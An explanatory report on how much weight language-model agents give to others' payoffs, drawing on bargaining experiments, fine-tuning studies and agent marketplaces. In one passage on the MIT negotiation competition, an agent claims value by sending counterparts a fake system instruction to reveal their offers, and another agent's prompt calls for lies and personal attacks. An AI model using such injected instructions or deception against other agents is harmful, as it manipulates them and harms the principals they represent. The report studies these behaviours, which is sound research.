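A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others can threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about. It is a safe Pareto improvement for threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking a business. If the business's agent cares just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts, the rival can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is equally effective, but carrying it out doesn't harm the business.

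Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models treat both kinds of threat alike in 101 scenarios. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which a model detected the new kind of threat, rewrote it as the ordinary kind, and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. This method had the fewest side effects in other situations. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old, and the tests measured only the agents' responses, not whether a rival would believe that an agent had the goal and change its threat.

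A burned $100 still matters to an altruist. An agent that gives its rival's welfare a weight of 0.25 counts the rival's $100 loss as a loss of 25, whichever threat the rival carries out. The surrogate goal removes the harm to the agent's principal but not this loss.

DiGiovanni suggests that an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal cares about threats against it, so it has a reason not to demand too much, while an agent that sets its demands first doesn't yet care about those threats and might demand more. Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even when it can't reach any human.

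## How much weight language models give to others

Most of the welfare weights in the examples so far have been assumptions. A language model has no specified weight, so researchers have to infer one from its choices. This is hard because one choice can fit several motives, and a model that looks generous in one game may look selfish or even spiteful in another.

### Inferring a weight from choices

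Dictator games give the simplest evidence, because the other player cannot refuse or retaliate. Suppose a model chooses between pairs of payoffs, with its own listed first. If it picks (50, 60) over (60, 20), it gives up 10 so that the other player gets 40 more, which implies that it gives the other player's payoff a weight of at least 0.25. If it also picks (60, 20) over (50, 40), it won't give up 10 to get the other player 20 more, so the weight is at most 0.5. More choices narrow the range.

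To measure the weight a model gives to another agent's payoff, the choices need to vary how much the model gives up for each unit the other agent receives. When dividing 100 units, an agent with a linear objective keeps everything at any weight below 1, so that choice reveals very little about a model's weight.

Experiments also need to separate concern for the other player from a dislike of unequal outcomes. Both motives favour (50, 60) over (60, 20), where the first number is the model's own payoff. But a model that picks (45, 90) over (50, 60) gives up 5 points to give 30 more to a player who is already ahead, which an agent that only dislikes inequality would not do. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses people's answers to six two-option dictator games, run by Charness and Rabin in 2002, to tune AI agents for self-interest, efficiency and aversion to inequality.

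### Offers that the other side can refuse

In an ultimatum game, a proposer may make a generous offer to avoid rejection. Suppose a self-interested proposer is dividing 100 units and believes that the chance of acceptance rises linearly from zero, for an offer of nothing, to certainty, for an offer of 50. Offering y then earns the proposer (100 − y)·y/50 on average. This is highest when y is 50, so the proposer offers half despite giving no weight to the responder's welfare.

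A proposer can offer more than half without giving the responder a large weight. If a proposer with weight w believes that an offer of y has a y per cent chance of acceptance, its best offer is 50/(1 − w). This is 50 for a self-interested proposer and 66.7 for one with a weight of 0.25.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, had six language models play this game with hypothetical sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and its counterpart was either a person or another AI. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop. The amounts below are percentages of the sum, and the third column gives the change in percentage points:

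| Model | Average offer | Change when the responder is human | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +6.8 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | −23.6 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | +27.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | no clear change | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | +6.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | +12.9 | 36.3 |

People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average. Araujo and Uhlig sort the models' behaviour into three modes. In "Spock" mode, a model maximises its payoff by offering almost nothing and accepting almost anything. In "Human" mode, it offers roughly equal splits and rejects low offers. In "Altruistic" mode, it gives away considerably more than half. A model can switch modes when the stakes or players change.

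They also report that four models were more generous to people than to other AIs, but Gemma offered people much less.

Larger sums made four of the models less generous. Each tenfold increase lowered their offers by 5 to 13 percentage points, raised Gemma's by about 6 points, and had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini's. A fixed welfare weight in a linear objective can't explain this, because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best percentage to offer unless it changes the risk of refusal.

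Who the model was acting for mattered even more. According to the paper's most detailed regression, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself, but only about 7 per cent when it advised a person. So its generosity with its own imaginary money is weak evidence of how generous it would be with a principal's money.

Mistral's behaviour as proposer and responder also doesn't fit a single weight. It offered 62 per cent on average, which suggests concern for the responder. But a responder with a linear objective accepts any offer if its weight is zero or more, because refusal leaves both players with nothing. To refuse everything below 46.7 per cent, such a responder would need a weight of about −0.88.

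### Why the models might have been generous

The models' explanations mostly cite the risk that an offer will be refused. In one, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to maximise the chance of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig found that the explanations often described fairness as a way to make acceptance more likely. They warn that these explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer.

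Some of the models' explanations also showed misunderstanding, such as calling the game zero-sum when a refusal leaves both players worse off, or recommending tit-for-tat in a game with only one round.

Models may also be imitating human text. A model trained on people's writing about fair division may offer half because people usually do. Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the explanations that models rarely copied published experimental results, but a model could reproduce a human habit without mentioning its source.

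They suggest that the most generous offers result from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards helpful answers. This training might make models too polite to bargain well. It's a reasonable guess, but they didn't compare the same model before and after such training. GPT-5 mini, which they also class as trained to follow instructions, offered only 7.5 per cent.

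Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much money the proposers gave up, and find large losses for every model. A proposer can lose money through greed as well as generosity. When DeepSeek's model advised a person who faced an AI, it offered about 10 per cent. When it played the AI responder, it demanded between about 13 and 27 per cent, depending on the stakes. A responder that behaved like DeepSeek's model would therefore have refused every offer, leaving the person with nothing.

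### Compromise between paired foragers

A dictator or a proposer makes one decision, whereas *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies how paired agents adjust to each other over 60 rounds. Each agent chose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of losing points in a predator attack. Both agents went to the midpoint of their choices and received the same outcome.

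All 800 agents used Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold about risk. They first played 120 rounds alone, which showed what each preferred. Okada and colleagues then fitted three models to each agent's choices. In the first, the agent ignored its partner. In the second, having a partner changed its appetite for risk. In the third, it valued each location at

w·(closeness to the partner's expected choice) + (1 − w)·(its own preference)

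The third model fitted best for 53 per cent of agents and 68 per cent of the 764 people who had played the same game. The average w was 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people. For 42 per cent of agents and 22 per cent of people, w was zero or negative.

This w measures a player's willingness to move towards its partner's choice. A player that wants the pair to end up at location 5 and expects its partner to choose 7 should choose 3. If it moves towards 7 instead, it gives up some influence over the result. This is not a welfare weight in the sense used so far, because both players got the same points, so an agent that valued its partner's points would make the same choices as one that valued only its own.

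The agents compromised on average, but they gave up that influence differently from people. For every step between the two players' choices, people moved 0.37 of a step closer in the next round, while agents moved 0.08. When a partner moved one step, people moved 0.15 of a step in the opposite direction, so they tended to return concessions. The agents' response was 0.02 of a step, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they did not reciprocate as people did.

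Self-interest may explain some of the agents' compromise. Among agents, the cautious partner moved further, and moving forward usually earned it more points, whereas among people the bolder partner moved further. The average w also varied from 0.00 when bold agents met neutral ones to 0.39 when cautious agents met neutral ones, although all of them used the same language model.

### Training an objective into a model

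If a model's existing concern for others is unsuitable, a developer can try to replace it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* by training GPT-4o further on a small set of examples, a process called fine-tuning.

In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, GPT-4o without extra training cooperated 97 per cent of the time as first mover, compared with 30 per cent for people. Changing the payoffs made little difference to GPT-4o's rate. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game.

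Lu and colleagues summarised these choices with a formula that subtracts a penalty for being ahead of the other player and another for being behind. For GPT-4o the penalties were 0.61 and 0.035 per unit of difference. We can convert them into welfare weights if we leave out a small third term. When GPT-4o is ahead, its objective is

own − 0.61(own − other) = 0.39·own + 0.61·other

so its weight on the other player is about 1.6. When it's behind, the weight is about −0.03. The corresponding figures for people are 0.32 and −0.14. Lu and colleagues treat the formula as a summary of behaviour rather than a description of what happens inside the model.

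They then trained two new versions, one meant to maximise its own expected payoff and the other meant to follow the Kantian formula that Rivero-Wildemauwe used for moral agents, with the degree of morality, k, set to 0.5. Neither version was trained to value the other player's payoff.

Each version learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. For each game, the researchers calculated the best strategy under the chosen formula, assuming that the other player cooperated as often as people do. They wrote out the calculation and the answer, and trained the model to reproduce both. In most of the games, the chosen formula gave a different answer from rival motives such as altruism.

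In one example, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection pays 38. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. About 28 per cent of people return cooperation, so cooperating first is worth

0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

on average, compared with 43.7 for defecting. The self-interested agent should therefore cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover. The Kantian agent should cooperate first and return cooperation, but defect if the other player defects.

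The same method could train an agent to have a fixed welfare weight. At a weight of 0.25, the second mover should return cooperation, because it gives up 9 to give the first mover 47. It should also cooperate if the first mover defects, because it then gives up 4 to give the first mover 52. The training answers would have to show cooperation in both cases, or the agent would learn something other than a fixed weight.

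### How well the training worked

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games, then estimated the formula again:

| Agent | Penalty for being ahead (target) | Penalty for being ahead (estimate) | Kantian weight (target) | Kantian weight (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none set | 0.61 | none set | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
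| Kantian version | 0 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The training changed behaviour. The self-interested version never returned cooperation as second mover, while the Kantian version did so 89 per cent of the time. But both still showed an aversion to being ahead, and the self-interested version ended up further from its Kantian target than GPT-4o had been.

The self-interested version had not fully learned to maximise its payoff. In the least favourable ultimatum game, accepting paid 15 and refusing paid 10, yet it refused every time, while GPT-4o accepted 54 per cent of the time. The self-interested version also always cooperated as first mover, even when defecting would have paid more according to its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many games in which cooperating first was correct.

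The agents also played a pricing game in which two firms repeatedly set prices for competing products. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. Each agent played a copy of itself, with a prompt that emphasised either long-run profit or undercutting the rival. The average prices at the end were:

| Agent | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
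| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The training carried over in the sense that the three agents behaved differently in a game they had not trained on. Lu and colleagues consider the Kantian version's low prices consistent with its preferences, but the formula implies higher ones. A firm that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, since both firms profit from higher prices. Applying the formula to a single round gives a price of about 1.71, well above the competitive level. The Kantian version charged 1.44, so the objective that the researchers used to write its training answers does not explain its pricing.

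The prompt still had a large effect. Changing it moved each agent's price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the largest difference between two agents given the same prompt was 0.20.

### Prompts and rewards

The easiest way to set a model's objective is to describe it in a prompt. Lu and colleagues also tried this, telling GPT-4o to be self-interested or to balance self-interest with Kantian morality. It cooperated at high rates under both instructions and still responded little to the payoffs. However, they limited its answers to 20 characters, so it had no room to work through the payoffs before choosing.

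Newer models have followed such instructions more closely. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) told Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in plain language what to value. They measured altruism as the share of an agent's concern for money that goes to its partner's payoff. The average estimate across three games was 0.05 when the instructions called for a share of 0, and 0.93 when they called for a share of 1.

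But agents don't always behave as their prompts describe. One prompt in the foraging study told agents to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. Agents with this prompt were so cautious that Okada and colleagues used the prompt for their risk-averse group.

A third method is reward design in reinforcement learning, where the developer lets the agent play many games and rewards it after each one with, for example, x1 + 0.25·x2. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Unlike Lu and colleagues, the developer does not have to work out the right move in advance, so the method can be used for long negotiations that are too complicated to solve.

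The disadvantage is that the agent learns behaviour that worked against its training partners and may not work against others. An observer can also misjudge the agent's reward from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reinforcement-learning algorithms learned to keep prices high together. If each algorithm was rewarded only for its own profit, an observer who inferred a welfare weight from those prices could mistake profitable behaviour for concern about the rival.

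### Different weights in tests and games

Abels and colleagues tested whether a model gives others the same weight in different settings. They gave three models 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly adapted from tests that economists and psychologists use on people, and then had them play three games. In this part of the study, the instructions didn't tell the models what to value.

In the one-off choices, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own, which corresponds to a welfare weight of about 1. But in all three games, the weight they gave to their partner's money was close to zero.

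In one of the games, an agent gets back less than a token for each one it contributes, but the two players together get more than a token. Suppose the agent gets back 0.4 and its partner gets 0.8. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 1 contributes all its tokens, while one with a weight below 0.75 contributes none unless it expects its partner to reciprocate.

Poor planning could make a caring agent look selfish, so Abels and colleagues estimated the weight models gave to others together with short-sightedness, discounting of later rounds, a tendency to repeat actions and random error. They also told the models exactly how the partner would behave. Even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers to the one-off choices predicted.

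Some of the games reveal more about altruism than others. In one, the players had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and in another they used a resource that paid less the more they used it. In these two games, restraint out of self-interest can help both players. The contribution game reveals more because giving directly reduces the giver's payoff. In that game, Muse Glimmer and Qwen earned a lot and left little for their partners.

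No single stable weight describes how much language models value others' welfare. Huang and colleagues estimated from prisoner's dilemmas that GPT-4o gives others a weight of at least 0.80. That is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' results, which imply a weight of about 1.6 when GPT-4o is ahead and roughly zero when it is behind.

The models' behaviour is still fairly regular within a given setting. In the ultimatum games, the stakes and the types of player explained at least 84 per cent of the variation in offers for four of the six models. Abels and colleagues also found that a model of an agent's choices in one game helped predict its choices in the others. A welfare weight can therefore be a useful summary if it comes from a task similar to the one the agent will perform.

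A weight from the wrong task could lead to a very bad prediction. Suppose a developer wants to know how one of these models would split 100 units with a self-interested counterpart. The Nash bargaining solution gives the counterpart everything if the model's weight is about 1, as in the one-off choices, but only about 50 units if the weight is about zero, as in the games. Bargaining is probably more like the games, but none of the three games lets a player make or refuse an offer.

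## What negotiations between language-model agents show

Researchers have run many negotiations in which language models make offers, haggle and walk away. Most of these experiments vary the agents' tone, the model behind them or the information they hold, but not their objectives, which limits what we can learn from them about altruism. An agent can thank its counterpart in every message and still try to take the whole surplus, so a warm tone doesn't show that the agent places any weight on its counterpart's welfare.

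### Warmth and ruthlessness

The largest experiment was a competition organised at MIT. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and negotiated against every other agent. In one scenario, they haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated several issues, so each side could give way on one in return for another. The 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT's business school (MIT Sloan, 2026).

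Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on self-interest. The regressions in the 2025 version imply these results for an agent with a dominance score of zero:

| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-only talks that end in a deal | 55% | 73% |
| Multi-issue talks that end in a deal | 57% | 73% |
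| Agent's own points, all multi-issue talks | 1,199 | 1,458 |
| Agent's own points, completed deals only | 1,804 | 1,744 |
| Both sides' points, all multi-issue talks | 2,878 | 3,425 |
| Both sides' points, completed deals only | 4,296 | 4,297 |

Warm agents earned more in the multi-issue talks because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal, they earned slightly less, and the two sides' combined earnings were the same. So warmth helped agents keep talks from breaking down but did not help them find better trades across issues. In the price-only talks, warm agents also reached more deals but did not claim significantly more value overall.

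An agent's dominance score had almost no effect on the chance of a deal. In completed multi-issue deals, raising that score from 0 to 100 increased the agent's own result by about 41 points and reduced the combined total by about 11.

Warm agents could have earned less per deal without conceding more, if they also closed deals with tough counterparts. Suppose an agent can earn 50 from an easy counterpart and 30 from a tough one, and negotiates once with each. A cold agent that closes only the easy deal averages 50 per deal but 25 per negotiation. A warm agent that closes both deals, earning the same 50 from the easy counterpart, averages 40 per deal and 40 per negotiation.

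One competitor's agent, "The Art of the Deal", scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt called for extreme opening demands, lies, personal attacks and ultimatums. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, and that it struggled to claim value because so many of its talks failed. At the deal rates in the table, an agent that closes 55 per cent of its negotiations has to earn a third more per deal to match one that closes 73 per cent, assuming failed talks earn nothing.

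A self-interested responder in the ultimatum game would accept any offer that beat its outside option, however rude the proposer. The agents that walked away behaved more like the responder whose concern for the proposer turns negative after a low offer. They may also have copied how people react to insults in the model's training text, or have faced demands they could not meet. The prompt combined hostility with extreme demands, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations. But "The Art of the Deal" put its own payoff first and still did poorly, so it was a bad bargainer by a self-interested standard.

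The warm prompts often called for just as much self-interest. "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt made rapport the main goal but, as MIT Sloan reports, also told the agent to use what it learned by listening "to get every drop of value" from the deal. It reached many deals and claimed a lot of value. "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance. Its prompt told the agent to act as though it had no thought of its own gain, but also suggested offering $0 for a table in return for help with selling others.

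The competition therefore shows only how manner affects results, and the evidence for that is weak. Competitors wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. One of the coldest prompts read, in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible". Warmth and dominance together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in payoffs between negotiations.

Other features of the prompts mattered too. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its priorities and its walk-away point. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time, and it ranked in the top 1 per cent for value created and the top 7 per cent for value claimed. The agent that claimed the most value sent its counterparts a fake system instruction asking them to list their offers, from opening to best and final. Its counterparts rated it among the worst agents to deal with.

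### Instructions and model strength

Instructed style made less difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' real belongings on their behalf, without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the copy whose trades Anthropic carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

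People made about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic compared sales of the same items and estimates that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price differences only moved money between colleagues, but the extra deals could have made both sides better off. Participants didn't notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair.

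Some participants had asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for these higher asking prices, aggressive sellers did not do significantly better. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was also not a significant difference.

The estimates for aggressive buyers are too imprecise to establish Anthropic's conclusion that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95 per cent interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic also used the styles people had asked for instead of assigning them at random, and Claude then judged from the interviews who had wanted an aggressive agent.

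Some of the requests were only about manner, such as one for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. Others came closer to an objective, such as one from a participant who wanted to seem nice and to help colleagues take up new hobbies. If that person cared about the buyers, an agent that accepted a lower price was serving its principal well, even though the sale would rank lower in a comparison of prices. Anthropic didn't measure how much weight any agent gave to the other side's payoff.

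*Agentic Interactions*, a different marketplace experiment, found a larger role for instructions. People wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Who designed an agent often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with this one.

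Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives better evidence on instructions because the company ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

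The book market also shows a limit on altruism unrelated to bargaining. An agent that values the other side's welfare can't do much for it if the other agent doesn't know what its own principal wants. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their participants. If two agents swap books because each thinks its own person would prefer the other's, and each judgement is independently right 61 per cent of the time, both people gain in only 37 per cent of swaps and both lose in 15 per cent. Agents could do better by trading only when they are confident.

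Results from older or weaker models may also understate how well current agents bargain. *PieArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, matched or beat business students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes and received coaching just before the task. The researchers also tested scaffolding, or structure added around the model, based on joint intentionality, the idea that two parties act on a shared intention. The scaffolding greatly improved weaker models' results but helped the strongest models less. This suggests that it made up for poor reasoning, though it might also have changed what the agents were trying to achieve.

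### Generous offers in a chip-trading game

Agents told to pursue their own gain sometimes make offers that look altruistic. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 each to everyone, but each player had their own private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades, and people earned the increase in the value of their chips.

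The researchers then replayed the same games with separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs that updated their estimates of the others' values after each response and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. All players had the same stated aim and exchanged no messages beyond their offers.

People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. They proposed trades that earned them little or lost them money, and other copies of the model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

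Yet the Bayesian agents achieved the highest total gains, at 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 per cent, and Gemini 42 to 45 per cent.

The structure of the game explains why generous offers didn't produce larger gains. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. If the first player gives the second five blue chips, their combined value rises by $3.50, whatever the second pays in green chips:

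| Five blue chips in exchange for | Proposer gains | Other player gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 green chips | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 2 green chips | $0.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 green chip | −$0.50 | $4.00 | $3.50 |

The generous offers in the lower rows only divide the same total differently. They help if they persuade an agent to accept a trade it would otherwise refuse, but they can also do harm. The language models gave up chips early and then couldn't make better trades later. The Bayesian agents could tolerate refusals because they had more turns, and the trades they completed were well chosen.

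A positive welfare weight is a poor explanation for the generosity. An agent with a weight of 0.25 would prefer the last row of the table to no trade, because a quarter of the other player's $4.00 gain is more than its own $0.50 loss. But it would much prefer the first row, and would propose that if it expected the other player to accept. Apart from the risk of refusal, an agent would want to charge less only if its weight were above 1. Error or fear of refusal could explain a low price. Two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

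The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations, risk aversion and a dislike of unequal outcomes may have contributed, but they didn't test these causes separately. More elaborate prompts that had the models compare several proposals before choosing one did little to improve the results.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents negotiating over several issues can do better than meeting halfway on each one. Suppose a car buyer and a seller disagree about the delivery date and the warranty. Getting its way is worth 60 to the buyer on delivery and 20 on the warranty, while for the seller it is worth 20 on delivery and 60 on the warranty. Each gets 40 if they meet halfway on both issues, but 60 if the buyer decides the delivery date and the seller decides the warranty.

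Self-interested agents can reach this result by making an explicit trade. Agents with welfare weights above one-third would each give way on their less important issue without being asked, because each would lose 20 while the other gained 60. Both methods require each agent to know what the other wants most.

Such trades can also protect an altruist. When a self-interested agent divides a sum of money with an agent that has a weight of 0.5, the Nash bargaining solution gives the altruist nothing. In the car example, with no deal worth zero to both sides, the Nash solution stays at (60, 60) when the buyer is self-interested and the seller has a weight of 0.5, or any other weight below 1. The seller could give up more only by conceding on the warranty, losing 60 for every 20 the buyer gained.

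Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce tested whether language models use such knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, they had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Both agents used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. They drew each side's priorities at random and varied which side received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each agent had its own private utility function, so the objectives stayed the same across conditions.

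With 100 negotiations in each condition, the average results were as follows. A utility of 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal contract:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

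Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller did somewhat worse, but by little enough that chance could explain it. If these averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, and we count each failed negotiation as zero, the two sides' total falls from 0.95 to 0.87 per negotiation when only the seller is informed. Failures rose from 13 to 22, which could also be due to chance.

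In their reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they didn't ask for enough in return when they acted on this information. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or the interior, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who conceded the model or the interior received almost the same price as sellers who got their own preference.

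A fixed welfare weight doesn't explain these sellers' behaviour, although they resemble altruists who give things away unasked. The buyers ran on the same language model but tended to move against what they thought the seller wanted. It is more likely that the model had learned how sales staff treat customers. When sellers made concessions, they also tended to make no progress, or to lose ground, on the terms most important to them. An altruist with a weight below 1 has no reason to give up a term that matters more to it than to the buyer.

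In the negotiations over one type of car, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the importance each agent placed on price predicted it only weakly. An agent that starts from an arbitrary figure and moves towards the other agent's offer may therefore seem generous without giving up anything it could have expected to get.

In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required agents to plan an exchange before each offer by naming something to give and something to ask for. Without the plan, telling both sides about each other's priorities reduced the average distance between completed deals and the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053, but raised the share of negotiations that failed from 5 to 13 per cent. When informed agents also had to plan, failures rose to 20 per cent and deals were no more efficient. Agents could state a sensible exchange,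 but the exchange they planned in one turn often conflicted with the one they planned in the next.

### How far the results match the theory

The theory predicts that altruistic agents will complete more worthwhile trades when values are private, and that an altruist will get a smaller share from a less altruistic counterpart. The warm agents in the MIT competition fit both predictions, but the second effect was far smaller than substantial altruism would produce. In completed multi-issue deals, a fully warm agent earned about 3 per cent less than a fully cold one. If both sides got nothing when talks failed and the counterparts were self-interested, a welfare weight of about 0.03 would produce that loss. Under the same assumptions, a weight of 0.25 would reduce the agent's payoff by a third.

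A self-interested agent can also earn more by being warm if a friendly tone makes others less likely to walk away, just as a proposer may offer half because it fears refusal. Self-interest and concern for others lead to different behaviour once there is no risk of refusal, because a self-interested agent would never knowingly accept a deal that was worse for its principal than walking away.

When agents bargain over price alone, the price only moves money between them, so their combined gain depends on whether they make a worthwhile deal. Warmth increased this gain by making deals more likely. When agents bargain over several issues, they can also increase it by agreeing on better terms. Warmth had no measurable effect on the combined gain within a deal, but information about priorities improved the terms in the Salesforce study.

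Gemini agents told to bargain aggressively also made most of the worthwhile trades when values were private, so a high deal rate is weak evidence that an agent cares about the other side.

### A direct test

A direct test would assign each agent a welfare weight and vary its tone separately. The test would use self-interested agents and agents with weights of 0.25 and 0.5, all running on the same model. Within each group, the researchers would instruct some agents to be warm and others to be curt. They would need to know every material payoff, including what each side would get if talks failed.

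They would also have to check that the agents had adopted the objective. Newer models follow plain-language instructions about what to value fairly closely in simple games, but a negotiation prompt might make them return to their earlier behavior. Each agent could play dictator games before and after the negotiation to measure how much weight it gives its counterpart's welfare, both when it has more than its counterpart and when it has less.

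Having two agents divide 100 units with full information would give the clearest prediction. Against a curt, self-interested counterpart, the Nash solution gives a self-interested agent 50 units, but gives only 33.3 to an agent that puts a weight of 0.25 on its counterpart's payoff. The agent's tone doesn't change either prediction. If only tone changed the split, the effect would come from the agent's manner rather than its concern for its counterpart. If every pair split the units evenly, the agents would probably be following a norm of equal division, and their stated objectives would explain little about how they bargain.

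The test should also include negotiations over several issues, with and without information about the other side's priorities. In the car example, the Nash solution gives both sides 60 whenever both weights are below 1. An altruist that ended up with much less would be bargaining badly, since an efficient agreement never requires it to concede on the warranty.

Researchers could test how altruism affects deal rates by giving the agents private values. In the double auction, weights of 0.25 on the other agent's welfare raise the share of worthwhile trades completed from 56 to 69 per cent. About 210 worthwhile trades in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If self-interested language models already complete more than 90 per cent of such trades, altruism has little room to raise the rate. The researchers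 could then make refusals more common by limiting each agent to a single sealed bid.

Studies of these negotiations should report payoffs for every negotiation, counting failed talks at the disagreement point, which is the payoff each agent gets without a deal. An average over completed deals leaves out the losses from failed talks and penalises agents that reach agreement with difficult counterparts.

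## Effects on principals, selfish counterparts and outsiders

An agent that values the other side's welfare can make a deal that both agents prefer but that leaves its own principal worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this kind of conflict using games with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents, which choose the actions, and one for the principals, who live with the results.

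### Loyalty and cooperation on the road

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion costs each car 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. A car whose passenger would rather see the sea has the wrong objective. To set that problem aside, suppose both passengers have the same payoffs as their cars:

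| | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

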